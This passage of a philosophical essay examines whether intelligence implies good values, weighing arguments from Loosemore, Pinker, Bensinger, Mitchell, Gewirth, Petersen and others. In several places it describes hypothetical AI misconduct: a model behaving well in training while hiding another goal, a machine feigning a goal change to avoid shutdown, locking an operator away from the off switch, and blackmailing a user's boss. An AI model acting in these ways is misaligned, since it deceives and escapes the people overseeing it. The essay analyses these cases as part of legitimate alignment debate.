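Richard Loosemore tried to show that a machine like this would be incoherent. The title character of Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) is an AI whose instructions are to maximise human happiness, and which decides to do it with dopamine drips. Loosemore says that he needs no assumptions about human values to object to this, only accepted standards of logical consistency. His argument goes roughly as follows:

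1. People who predict the nanny's behaviour have a particular design in mind. The machine reasons with explicit statements, including a statement of its goal, and acts to maximise a number that measures how far it prefers each outcome.
2. They also assume that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no protest or contrary evidence can make it wonder whether its reasoning went wrong. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
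3. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning was fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short, so its conclusions may depend on where it happened to stop.
4. A machine that knew all this and still treated its conclusions as beyond question would be contradicting itself.
5. It would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take account of as much context as possible. It would also protect any code that checked its plans against what the programmers said they wanted.

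Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the nanny that its plan must come from a design error, because the plan conflicts with their intentions. He says the frightening story makes sense only if the nanny replies, "I don't care."

Whether a coherent machine could give that reply depends on its goal. An obliging nanny is a machine whose goal is to do whatever its programmers meant by "happiness", and a dopamine nanny is one whose goal is to raise dopamine levels in human brains. Both know they make mistakes. When the programmers say "That isn't what we meant," the obliging nanny learns that it misread its goal, and it stops. The dopamine nanny learns only what the programmers wanted, which it probably knew already.

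The dopamine nanny can be as humble about its reasoning as Loosemore likes. It can double-check that the drips work, consider that the pumps might fail, and ask outside experts whether it has overlooked a better drug. None of this gives it a reason to question whether dopamine is worth raising. It did not arrive at that goal by reasoning, so doubts about its reasoning don't apply to the goal.

Loosemore's fourth step is therefore a good objection to a machine that can't doubt its own beliefs, but it doesn't apply to a machine with the wrong goal. He extends it to both by treating a conflict with the programmers' intentions as an error in the machine's reasoning. In the dopamine nanny's case, the programmers made the error when they gave it its goal.

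The prediction that the machine would repair itself fails for the same reason. The dopamine nanny might well rebuild itself to reason more flexibly, since better reasoning would help it deliver more dopamine. But it would also predict that giving weight to people's objections would make it deliver less, so it would not make that change.

Loosemore makes a fair point against Yudkowsky, who had suggested code that checks the machine's goals against what the programmers want, but worried that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before it acts would rewire anybody's brain before checking. He is right if the rule covers every action, because rewiring a brain is an action. Yudkowsky's worry applies to a machine that tries to *maximise* the programmers' satisfaction, because rewiring their brains would achieve that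 goal. The choice between these rules could matter enormously, but the designers have to choose the better rule and make it work, because a machine won't acquire it just by being intelligent.

Loosemore also had a better idea than many people of what capable AI would look like. His alternative to the logical machine was a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints reasonably well. He pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion of the other kind, people, already existed. Today's language models are neural networks and are much closer to his swarm than to the logical machine. In such a system, one badly worded sentence may be less likely to override everything else. But the design doesn't guarantee good goals, since those seven billion people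 included dictators and swindlers.

### Pinker's two statements

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the argument its best-known form in a 2018 essay for Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*, and again in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He calls the stories about paperclips and dopamine drips self-refuting because they require an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire human brains but wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He argues that engineers could not forget to install the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, because that ability "*is* intelligence". He says the same of the ability to interpret what a speaker intends. In the 2018 essay, he writes that a robot would obey "Grab the waiter" by lifting the head waiter into the air only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*.

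This argument is strong when applied to a machine that really does misunderstand. A robot that couldn't work out what "Grab the waiter" meant might hurt a waiter, but it wouldn't take over the world, because it would probably also fail to work out why two engineers were walking towards its power cable.

In the same essays, though, Pinker writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is answering people who expect a superintelligence to crave power. Humans crave it, he says, because natural selection made them compete, but a machine that engineers designed needn't. It could just as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, because if an intelligent creature can want to be eaten, it is hard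 to see why one couldn't want to make paperclips.

Pinker's two statements are consistent if weighing goals and understanding intentions are skills that an agent can use for any purpose. One of his examples is an AI that floods a town while keeping the water behind a dam at the right level. Its goals might be a steady water level, low running costs and little wear on the gates. These conflict, and a very intelligent controller will balance them extremely well. It may also understand that the engineers want the town to stay dry. But keeping the town dry isn't one of its goals, so it can still cause the flood.

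To rule out the flood, Pinker needs a controller that gives weight to the townspeople's goals and wants to do what the engineers intended. But that want is itself a goal, and he has said that goals are extraneous to intelligence. He relies on that separation to explain why an intelligent machine wouldn't seek power, so he can't then treat a goal as part of intelligence to explain why the machine wouldn't drown a town. He also doubts that engineers would give an untested machine that much control, but that argument doesn't depend on what "intelligence" means.

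### The genie that knows but doesn't care

"The genie knows, but doesn't care" has been the standard reply since 2013, when Rob Bensinger used it as the title of an essay. Bensinger is a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes the central passage, in which Bensinger argues that programmers don't fully understand human values when they write a machine's goal. Their imperfect version, he argues, keeps driving the machine's actions long after it has become smart enough to understand those values fully.

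Programmers could try telling the young machine to switch to what people really want as soon as it is smart enough to know what that is. Bensinger answers that they have to put this instruction into code too, before anything in the machine can tell what they mean by it. If they get the instruction slightly wrong, the mature machine will carry out the wrong version. Barnett adds that the genie in the slogan pursues exactly the goal it was given, so it isn't disobedient, but it doesn't care what the programmers had in mind.

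People are in much the same position with regard to evolution. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett also quotes points out that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for reproduction. Plenty of people have learned this without deciding that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that shaped their desires and feel no pressure to adopt its "aim" as their own.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows why a hand-written goal is likely to be wrong. A man in a wheelchair has a device that brings about whatever outcome he specifies. His mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He could keep adding conditions for a long time, because he cares about her health, her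 state of mind, the family dog and many other things he would never think to list. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the story is about how much a machine's *goals* would have to contain. He says he never argued that a superintelligence would have trouble understanding people.

Critics of the slogan object that nobody writes a language model's goals by hand. Bensinger's programmers also had to fix the goal before the machine understood anything, but a language model first learns a great deal about people from their writing, and its developers then train it to behave well. As one commenter on Barnett's post puts it, designers can now build a system from parts that already contain the concepts they want it to respect, and can point to those concepts directly.

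This is a good objection to Bensinger's story about timing. If developers can use what a model already knows, they may not need to spell out a whole morality, as the man in the wheelchair would have had to. But knowing what is right is still different from caring about it. A language model can use what it knows about right and wrong to comfort a widow or to write a convincing murderer, so its training still has to determine how it uses that knowledge.

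### What language models know about right and wrong

Barnett's post about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, started a long dispute about how much this new situation should reassure people. He focuses on producing a usable measure of how good or bad an outcome is, which takes more than understanding human values but less than caring about them. A machine that merely understood human values might keep quiet or lie about them, whereas GPT-4 will identify bad outcomes in plain English about as reliably as an ordinary person. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would never understand them.

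Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers used to present this task as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said Mickey's goal left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron. He concludes that one part of alignment is easier than MIRI made it sound.

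Yudkowsky replied that the distinction between predicting what people want and wanting it had always been central to his thinking, and that the second was the hard part. Another reply compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random number and asking whoever answers what is good. That instruction is also short, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Defenders of Barnett called this a bad analogy because a stranger on the telephone knows little about the decision and thinks more slowly than the machine, while a language model's knowledge of ethics is in the same system that makes the plans. This does make the knowledge easier to use, but the system must still be motivated to act on it.

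Bensinger came close to answering the question Hibbard asked in 2006. He wrote that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. If a machine has a false belief about steel, its bridge will fall down even if nobody thought to test that belief, but a machine that is indifferent to human life can build a bridge that stands for a century. A machine therefore corrects many of its factual mistakes simply by learning about the world, while its preferences improve only if somebody deliberately works on them.

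The commenter 1a3orn replied that developers can make training penalize wrong preferences as heavily as they like. If half of the training examples reward decent behaviour, training penalizes a model as much for wrong preferences as for wrong facts. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that developers train to want as many diamonds as possible. Suppose it actually wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that acting as if it wanted diamonds is the best way to get to do so. It will make the same choices in training as an AI that wants diamonds, so training will not favour one over the other.

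Each of them is right about a different kind of fault. Training can correct a bad preference that shows up in the model's behaviour while its developers are watching, but it is much less able to correct one that produces good behaviour during training and different behaviour later. The answer to Hibbard's question depends on how common the second kind is, which nobody in the exchange showed.

GPT-4's polite answers are weak evidence of whether it cares about people. Suppose that a model that cares about people answers 98% of ethical questions well, and a model that only knows what people approve of answers 97% well. Maya is testing a model that she thinks is equally likely to be either kind. She asks it 100 questions, and it answers 98 of them well. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that it cares rise only to about 1.2 to 1. She would learn more from situations in which the two kinds of model would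 behave very differently.

The same arithmetic should make people less sure that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. One commenter asked people who are sure of this how they knew, and what they would observe differently if they were wrong. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett is more hopeful than in his longer post. He grants that GPT-4 may understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises naturally, as it would in a person. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, agrees that current models care about people's preferences, but asks whether they would still care in new situations and with much greater power. He also points out that users could still persuade these models to ignore their guardrails.

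The evidence partly supports Tom. He said that a capable machine would understand what people mean, and language models began to do this long before they could overpower anyone. But he also argued that good behaviour would come with intelligence. The models needed further training to act on what they understood, and some can recognise their own conduct as unwanted after engaging in it.

### Mitchell's stronger claim

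The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that intelligence and values can't be separated in the way Bensinger describes. Her *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019) discusses a machine imagined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, which has the job of restoring carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides to get rid of all the people. She objects that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that these can't easily be separated from the rest. In her view, a general AI would develop its objectives along with its other abilities, by living in human society. Its common sense, values and judgment about other people would keep those objectives in check, and she says that without these qualities general intelligence "cannot exist".

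Mitchell is making a claim about how minds form, and evidence could count for or against it. Although she uses the words "cannot exist", she also writes "I can't prove it, but I believe", which nobody would say about something true by definition. In a later column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she says that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert goals. She thinks a general AI's goals would have to develop through a social and cultural upbringing, as a child's do.

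Language models support Mitchell's view in one respect. They got their common sense from an enormous amount of human culture, after earlier attempts to build general intelligence from pure logic had failed. But developers have changed models' behavior a good deal by training them on people's ratings of their answers, which is closer to inserting goals than Mitchell expected. Progress has also been much faster than she expected in 2019, when she thought generally intelligent AI was "many decades, if not centuries" away.

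One of Mitchell's arguments comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People can't use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill, even though neurons do fancy calculations all the time, and a thinking computer might have no better access to its own circuits. Mitchell suggests that other supposed human weaknesses, such as emotions and irrational biases, may likewise be part of what makes general intelligence possible. Hofstadter could be right about the thinking part of the machine, but a thinking computer can use a calculator, as people do, so a weakness that comes with having a mind needn't limit what the mind can do with tools.

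Psychopaths, who feel little empathy or remorse, are a harder test for Mitchell's argument. They grow up in human society and have emotions, desires and a firm sense of self. Some are charming and very good at judging what others will believe. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that AI systems without explicit goals to the contrary would behave "like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources", a prediction Loosemore quotes and disputes. If a psychopath can meet Mitchell's requirements, a machine could meet them and still be dangerous.

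Mitchell could reply that psychopaths do not have good social judgment. Many are impulsive and quarrelsome and end up in prison, which might show that a lack of feeling impairs planning. This hypothesis is reasonable and, if true, supports a statistical link between intelligence and decency. But one patient and successful psychopath is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. If she said that a successful psychopath didn't have *real* social judgment, she would again be arguing by definition.

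She could also say that psychopaths depend on a society that other people keep going, and that a whole population of them would never have developed language, schools or science. This may well be true, but an AI system, like a psychopath, gets those things from human beings and doesn't have to invent them.

If Russell's machine had common sense, it would understand people well enough to know that nobody wanted the population reduced to zero. It would drop the plan if it cared about people, but otherwise it would just know not to announce it.

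### Values that evolution made

Heylighen explains in more detail why intelligence and values might grow together. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he says that evolution equips animals with "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that select among possible actions before natural selection does. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it. Over time these mechanisms became more numerous and more abstract, from taste and pain to fear, curiosity and social norms. Even eyesight picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the neutral background. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

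Heylighen thinks any real-world intelligence needs something similar to get round the frame problem. He estimates that a game of chess with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns can go in about 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can be written in 10^2000 ways. A language model narrows these down by picking likely next words, and Heylighen argues that human values shape which words are likely. After "Killing innocent people is", the word "wrong" is far more probable than "OK". He thinks a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest feeding it human flesh.

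Chess programs are a problem for this argument because they can beat any human player without having a variety of values. They avoid searching all 4 × 10^88 sequences by judging positions only on how likely they are to lead to a win. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts work for one kind of problem and don't easily transfer to others, and that an open world demands many more of them. But a machine could have thousands of ways to tell what matters and use them all for one purpose. The same cues can also serve opposite goals, as when a poacher looks for the same tracks as a gamekeeper who wants to protect the deer.

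Heylighen also gives the best reason to doubt that an evolved mind's values will be good. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and blames the same competitive drive for wars, coups, poisonings and the schemes of would-be Roman emperors. Those emperors' intelligence involved values as much as anyone's does. His argument that people needn't fear AI relies on AI lacking the drives that evolution gave to living things. He says language models have only preferences acquired from human text and from training that rewards them for being useful.

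Heylighen expects models to learn mostly good values from their training text. He thinks that authors mainly write what their readers find acceptable, and that the text is highly unlikely to include plans for murder, theft or overthrowing a government. But people have written an enormous number of crime novels, war memoirs and histories of Rome, and a model trained on them can continue a sentence as a decent person would or as a poisoner would. Heylighen also describes an AI that tries to save a user's job by digging up incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss, and he says that developers need to build guardrails against such behavior. If models reliably acquired ordinary human values along with their knowledge, they would need fewer guardrails.

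His claim that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models is therefore too strong. He may have shown that a model trained on human writing is unlikely to end up caring only about paperclips. But the thesis is that a capable agent *could* have such a goal, and he hasn't shown that it's impossible to train a model to have one.

Engineers could test the connection between good values and intelligence. In a secure setting, they could train a capable model further until it pursued some harmful goal, then measure how well it planned, wrote software and persuaded people. If intelligence depends on good values, these abilities should collapse. If they fell by only 5%, Mitchell and Heylighen would be right that the two are connected, but the harmful model would still have 95% of its ability.

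## The claim that a truly rational machine would not pursue a harmful goal

Tom might accept that the paperclip machine could understand Maya perfectly and still not care what she wants, but argue that not caring is irrational. On this view, a truly rational machine would examine its goal, see that a universe full of paperclips is worthless, and abandon the goal. Whether he is right depends on whether a final goal can be irrational. Philosophers were debating that question long before computers existed.

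### Hume and Kant

David Hume thought that reason discovers facts and works out how to get things, while desires determine what is worth getting. In 1739 he wrote, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) treats this line as a problem that AI designers still face. Hume thought reason could correct a desire that rests on a mistake. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it once he learns that it tastes foul. But reason cannot correct a desire that rests on no mistake. Hume said that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Someone with that preference would be a monster, but on Hume's view he would not be irrational.

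Immanuel Kant thought that reason also limits what people may choose, whatever they want. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working. The man therefore can't consistently will that everyone follow his policy, even if he cares nothing for the lender.

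The paperclip machine is harder to fault by this test. Its policy is to turn everything into paperclips, and if everyone else adopted the same policy, there would be even more paperclips. Kant also held that rational beings must never treat one another merely as means, and the machine violates that rule. But Tom would have to show that violating it is a mistake in reasoning, which people who side with Hume deny.

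### Two rankings and four axioms

Economists and AI researchers often use "rational" in a more exact sense, from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s they proved that if an agent's preferences obey four axioms, the agent chooses as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and always picked the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

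Imagine two machines that have to decide the future of a town of 10,000 people. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Paperclips | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the town | 100 million | 0 |
| Share it | 40 million | 7,000 |
| Spare it | 0 | 10,000 |

The paperclip machine ranks options by the number of paperclips it can expect, so it prefers Convert to Share and Share to Spare. The care machine ranks them by the number of healthy people it can expect, so its order is the reverse. Here is how they do on the axioms:

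- **Completeness:** Given any two options, including gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Both machines pass because each only has to compare two numbers.
- **Transitivity:** An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Both machines pass, since 100 million is more than 40 million and 40 million is more than 0, and the same goes for 10,000, 7,000 and 0.
- **Continuity:** Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. For the paperclip machine, a 40% chance of Convert and a 60% chance of Spare is as good as Share, because both are worth 40 million paperclips. For the care machine, the matching gamble is a 70% chance of Spare and a 30% chance of Convert.
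- **Independence:** An agent that prefers A to B still prefers A when the same chance of some third outcome is added to both. Suppose that a coin toss will spare the town if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the machine gets whichever of Convert and Share it picked beforehand. The paperclip machine expects 50 million paperclips from picking Convert and 20 million from picking Share, so it still prefers Convert. The care machine expects 8,500 healthy people from Share and 5,000 from Convert, so it still prefers Share.

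A machine whose goal was to fill the town with left shoes could also satisfy all four axioms. If an agent assigns any number it likes to each outcome and ranks gambles by their average, its preferences will obey the axioms. The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what those preferences are about.

Some preferences do fail von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard of rationality, because they are circular. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) recalls a finding that worried the pioneers of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Rats deprived of both food and sex preferred sex to exploration, exploration to food, and food to sex. A trader could exploit an agent with such preferences by charging it a small fee for each exchange, indefinitely. By this standard, the rats are less rational than the paperclip machine, whose preferences are consistent.

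Heylighen would object that decision theory assumes what Tom denies. It uses separate variables for what an agent knows and what it values, and treats them as independent. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the axioms prove the orthogonality thesis, because writing down a preference ranking doesn't show that anyone could build a mind with that ranking. But Tom still needs a standard of rationality beyond the axioms to call the paperclip machine irrational.

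### Gewirth's argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth offered such a standard in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He tried to show that anyone who acts at all must accept that other people have rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his reasoning from the point of view of the person acting, roughly as follows:

1. I act for a purpose, so I consider that purpose good, at least in the sense of being worth achieving. A burglar considers his burglary good in this sense.
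2. I can't achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being. Freedom means control over my own behaviour, and well-being includes life, health and the other things that successful action depends on. I must therefore regard both as necessary goods.
3. So I must have them, and other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. To say this is to claim a right to them.
5. I claim this right only because I am an agent with purposes. Other agents can say the same, so I must accept that all of them have the right too.

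Gewirth concludes that agents who interfere with other people's freedom and well-being contradict themselves. He also thinks that agents must help others secure both when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves.

The paperclip machine can accept the first two steps, since it needs electricity, working processors and nobody to switch it off. The standard objection is to the third step, which infers what other people should do from what I need. A chess player who is about to lose needs his opponent to overlook a checkmate, but he doesn't think she ought to overlook it. Similarly, the machine can want Maya to leave the off switch alone, and even lock her out of the building, without believing it would be wrong for her to use it.

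Gewirth replies that the right claimed in step 4 is a prudential right, justified by the agent's own interests or purposes, and not yet a moral one. This makes step 4 easier to accept but weakens step 5. If the machine's claim rests on its own purposes, then Maya's claim rests on hers. The machine can agree without contradiction that, given what Maya wants, it should leave her alone, and that, given what it wants, it should turn her into paperclips.

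The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who defends her own Kantian view, likewise objects that Gewirth treats reasons as private to each agent. Beyleveld (2013), in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on universalization*, calls this reading unfounded and says that Gewirth ties morality to the concept of being an agent. That would answer Korsgaard if Beyleveld could show that the concept includes giving weight to other agents' claims. If it does, the paperclip machine may not count as an agent, but it could still plan, and Maya would still have to deal with it.

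Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated a version of Gewirth's derivation into formal logic and checked it by computer. To make the argument valid, they had to add premises that Gewirth had left unstated. One of these is that if an agent must regard something as good for itself, then that thing ought to come about, provided that it is possible. They introduce this "ought" as an instrumental one, about what serves the agent's purposes, but a few lines later they use the same symbol for a duty on everyone else not to interfere. Critics reject this step from the agent's purposes to other people's duties. The software shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the paperclip machine can still reject the added premise.

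### Gewirth's argument applied to AI

Kornai hopes that a proof of this kind could restrain AI as mathematics does, so that even a very clever machine could no more violate Gewirth's principle than square the circle with ruler and compass. But a machine that ignored the principle could still kill people, and at most it would be contradicting itself. Kornai sees this difficulty and notes that people contradict themselves all the time, for instance when they think "I know I shouldn't, but" about a slice of cheesecake.

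He raises another problem that would remain even if the proof were perfect. Gewirth's principle protects agents, so a machine could obey it and still kill people if it didn't recognise them as agents. People have often excused cruelty to their enemies by calling them subhuman, and few anglers worry about the rights of the worms they use as bait.

In their later paper, Kornai and colleagues argue for tying safety to rationality because a machine's rationality should increase as it develops, while the values its makers trained into it may fade. But they leave open whether the part of the machine that reasons should control the part that maximises, or the other way round. They plan to try different designs in a closed test environment where the machine can only prove theorems. If the designers have to put moral reasoning in charge, a machine won't be moral just because it reasons well.

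Mark Waser also leaves this to the designers. His *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that morality functions to suppress or regulate selfishness. Waser asks whether a machine should have moral emotions that it cannot rewrite, just as people cannot rewrite theirs. Such emotions might make a machine much safer, but designers would not need to protect them from rewriting if reason alone always led the machine back to them.

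### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Tom might do better with an example than with a proof. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs: he knows the operation will hurt him, and when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. Most people feel that he is somehow irrational, and if they are right, a final goal can be irrational even when it rests on no factual mistake.

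Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, discusses this case and Bostrom's reply to it. Bostrom grants that the man may lack some of a fully rational agent's sensitivity to reasons, but says he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, and so extremely intelligent.

Sharon Street, another philosopher, imagined such a life in detail. Her character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will try to cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. Her Tuesday self will remember the whole plan, so she has to outwit somebody who knows everything she knows. Petersen concludes that Hortense fails even at getting what she wants, because she keeps changing her goals and fighting herself over them.

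This explains what is wrong with Hortense without saying that her goal is worthless. Her Monday preferences and her Tuesday preferences could each satisfy all four axioms, which apply only to preferences at a single moment, but the two sets conflict with each other. The paperclip machine doesn't have this problem because its goal is the same on both days.

Street also imagined a person who could ignore future Tuesdays without conflict, because every Tuesday he feels pain but doesn't mind it, like a Buddhist sage. He no longer seems irrational, and Petersen suggests that this is because he is simply avoiding distress, as everyone does.

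Tom could argue that Hortense's indifference would be irrational even without the conflict, because it is arbitrary to care about a pain on Wednesday but not about the same pain on Tuesday. Parfit would probably agree. But people care about many arbitrary things. A football fan may be miserable for a week because his team lost, and nobody thinks this makes him less able to run a company.

### Petersen's case for ethical superintelligence

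Petersen thinks the demand for coherence could still lead a machine to ethics through the way it learns its goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is much too vague to program. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips that snap as soon as anyone uses them, or clips that remain when nobody is left to use them. The machine would have to work this out for itself, and Petersen says it would then be reasoning about its final goal.

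It is hard to see how a machine could reason its way to a new final goal. If it revises its goal in light of some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal already, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen returns to this puzzle in *Machines learning values* (2020) and points out that people seem to manage such changes. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, for example, he seems to have learned something about what to want. Petersen suggests that the standard is coherence, meaning how well all of a person's beliefs and aims fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

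Petersen accepts that coherence alone doesn't guarantee kindness. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen's argument therefore depends on what a machine would believe about itself. Software can copy itself, divide and merge, so a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that carries on its project. It would have to make its goals cohere with those of its successors. It would also see its designers as predecessors in the same project, because they made it for a purpose, and it would see that they wanted paperclips people could use. The designers' goals grew out of other people's, so the machine would end up looking for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

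The backward step, from successors to predecessors, is the weakest. A machine has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they will decide how many paperclips get made. It has no such reason to care what its predecessors wanted, because they have already had their effect. A man may know that his grandfather founded the family brewery to make the best beer in Yorkshire and still sell it to a property developer without being incoherent. The step to everyone's goals is doubtful too. A machine can remove a conflict between paperclips and people by finding a compromise, but it can also do so by giving people no weight, since a single goal that ignores everyone else's is very coherent.

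Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has roughly six steps, and giving each an 82% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, also yields about 30%. He adds that "we would still be in serious trouble" if a simple goal, such as a precisely specified type of paperclip, could drive a superintelligent machine. His estimate is a reason to be somewhat less worried, and he says it should affect how people spend money on AI safety, but it can't support Tom's claim that a truly rational machine *would* drop a harmful goal.

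### Would a machine keep its goal?

Tom could also argue that a machine clever enough to question everything else would question its goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have made a similar point. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the machine may well be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain why in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose a paperclip machine considers making thumbtacks instead. It needs some way to decide which goal is better, and since it hasn't changed yet, it will choose the one that leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its current goal.

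People do sometimes change what they most care about, however. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives such as eating and breathing, which they don't revise. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause. He also says that people and machines may differ in this respect. But even if a machine did revise its goals as people do, the new goals might not be better. Some revolutionaries have thought about their lives and concluded that pity was a weakness.

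Miller and colleagues also describe cases where an agent gains by changing its goal. Suppose a paperclip machine is still weak enough for its programmers to switch it off. If it keeps its goal, it has a 10% chance of staying on and making a billion paperclips, for an expected 100 million. If it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and its programmers, they will trust it more, and its chance of staying on rises to 90%. Even if it then makes only 400 million paperclips, the expected number is 360 million, so the change is better by the standard of its original goal. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that modifies itself to always honour contracts so that others will deal with it.

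This helps Tom more than anything so far. If the change is real, the machine will keep caring about its programmers even after it becomes strong enough to ignore them. But it would do even better by only pretending to change. If the programmers couldn't tell the difference, it would have a 90% chance of making the full billion, for an expected 900 million. It therefore has a reason to change only if other agents can see, at least partly, what its goal is. That depends on people's tools for inspecting machines as well as on the machine's intelligence.

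Miller and colleagues add that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it does not need to win anyone's trust, and they accept the full orthogonality thesis for that case. They reject only a strong version of the thesis, the claim that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. Their examples are consistent with a weak version, in which each combination is possible in *some* environment.

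The changes do not always lead to good goals, either. In one of their stories, a paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. A powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The paperclip machine now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, even though both of its decisions were sensible.

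Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. A student who wants to be a doctor is irrational if he refuses to study. But if he stops wanting to be a doctor, he no longer has a goal that he is failing to pursue. This is persuasive when a goal fades, but less so when an agent deliberately gets rid of a goal it still has. If a machine now wants as many paperclips as possible over the next thousand years, and presses a button to stop itself wanting them, it knowingly does something that it expects will result in fewer paperclips. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, they have shown only that a rational machine may drop its goal, while Tom needs to show that it must, and that it will replace the goal with a better one.

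### Competition between goals

Competition might eliminate bad goals even if reflection doesn't. Miller and colleagues imagine a universe crowded with equally capable machines, in which any machine that falls slightly behind its rivals does not survive. Each can gain a small advantage by giving a little less weight to its original goal and a little more to being a good ally or a frightening enemy. Any machine that stopped making this trade would fall behind, so they all give up nearly all of their original goals and end up with almost the same goal, the one best suited to survival.

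In 2026, some followers of the philosopher Nick Land argued that machines that value intelligence for its own sake would tend to outcompete machines with goals like making paperclips. In their view, a paperclip machine would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics improved, and it would spend effort on paperclips that a rival would spend on becoming more capable. They accept that a paperclip machine is possible, and they say that the winners needn't be kind to people.

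One reply is that the paperclip machine can also pursue intelligence as a means, and put off making paperclips until it has beaten its rivals. Its goal may also slow it down only slightly. Suppose two machines double in size every year, but one loses 1% of its size each year because of its paperclip goal. After 100 years the other would be only about 2.7 times as big, and both would have outgrown the Earth long before then. And if one machine gets far enough ahead early on, it can prevent rivals from appearing, which makes a silly goal much less of a competitive disadvantage.

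Kornai hopes that competition will favour machines that follow Gewirth's principle, but he still needs a theorem to show that it will. Without one, Maya has little reason to expect competition to protect her. A machine whose goal is to be as intelligent as possible has as much use for her atoms as one whose goal is to make paperclips, because it can turn them into computers.

### What "irrational" can still mean

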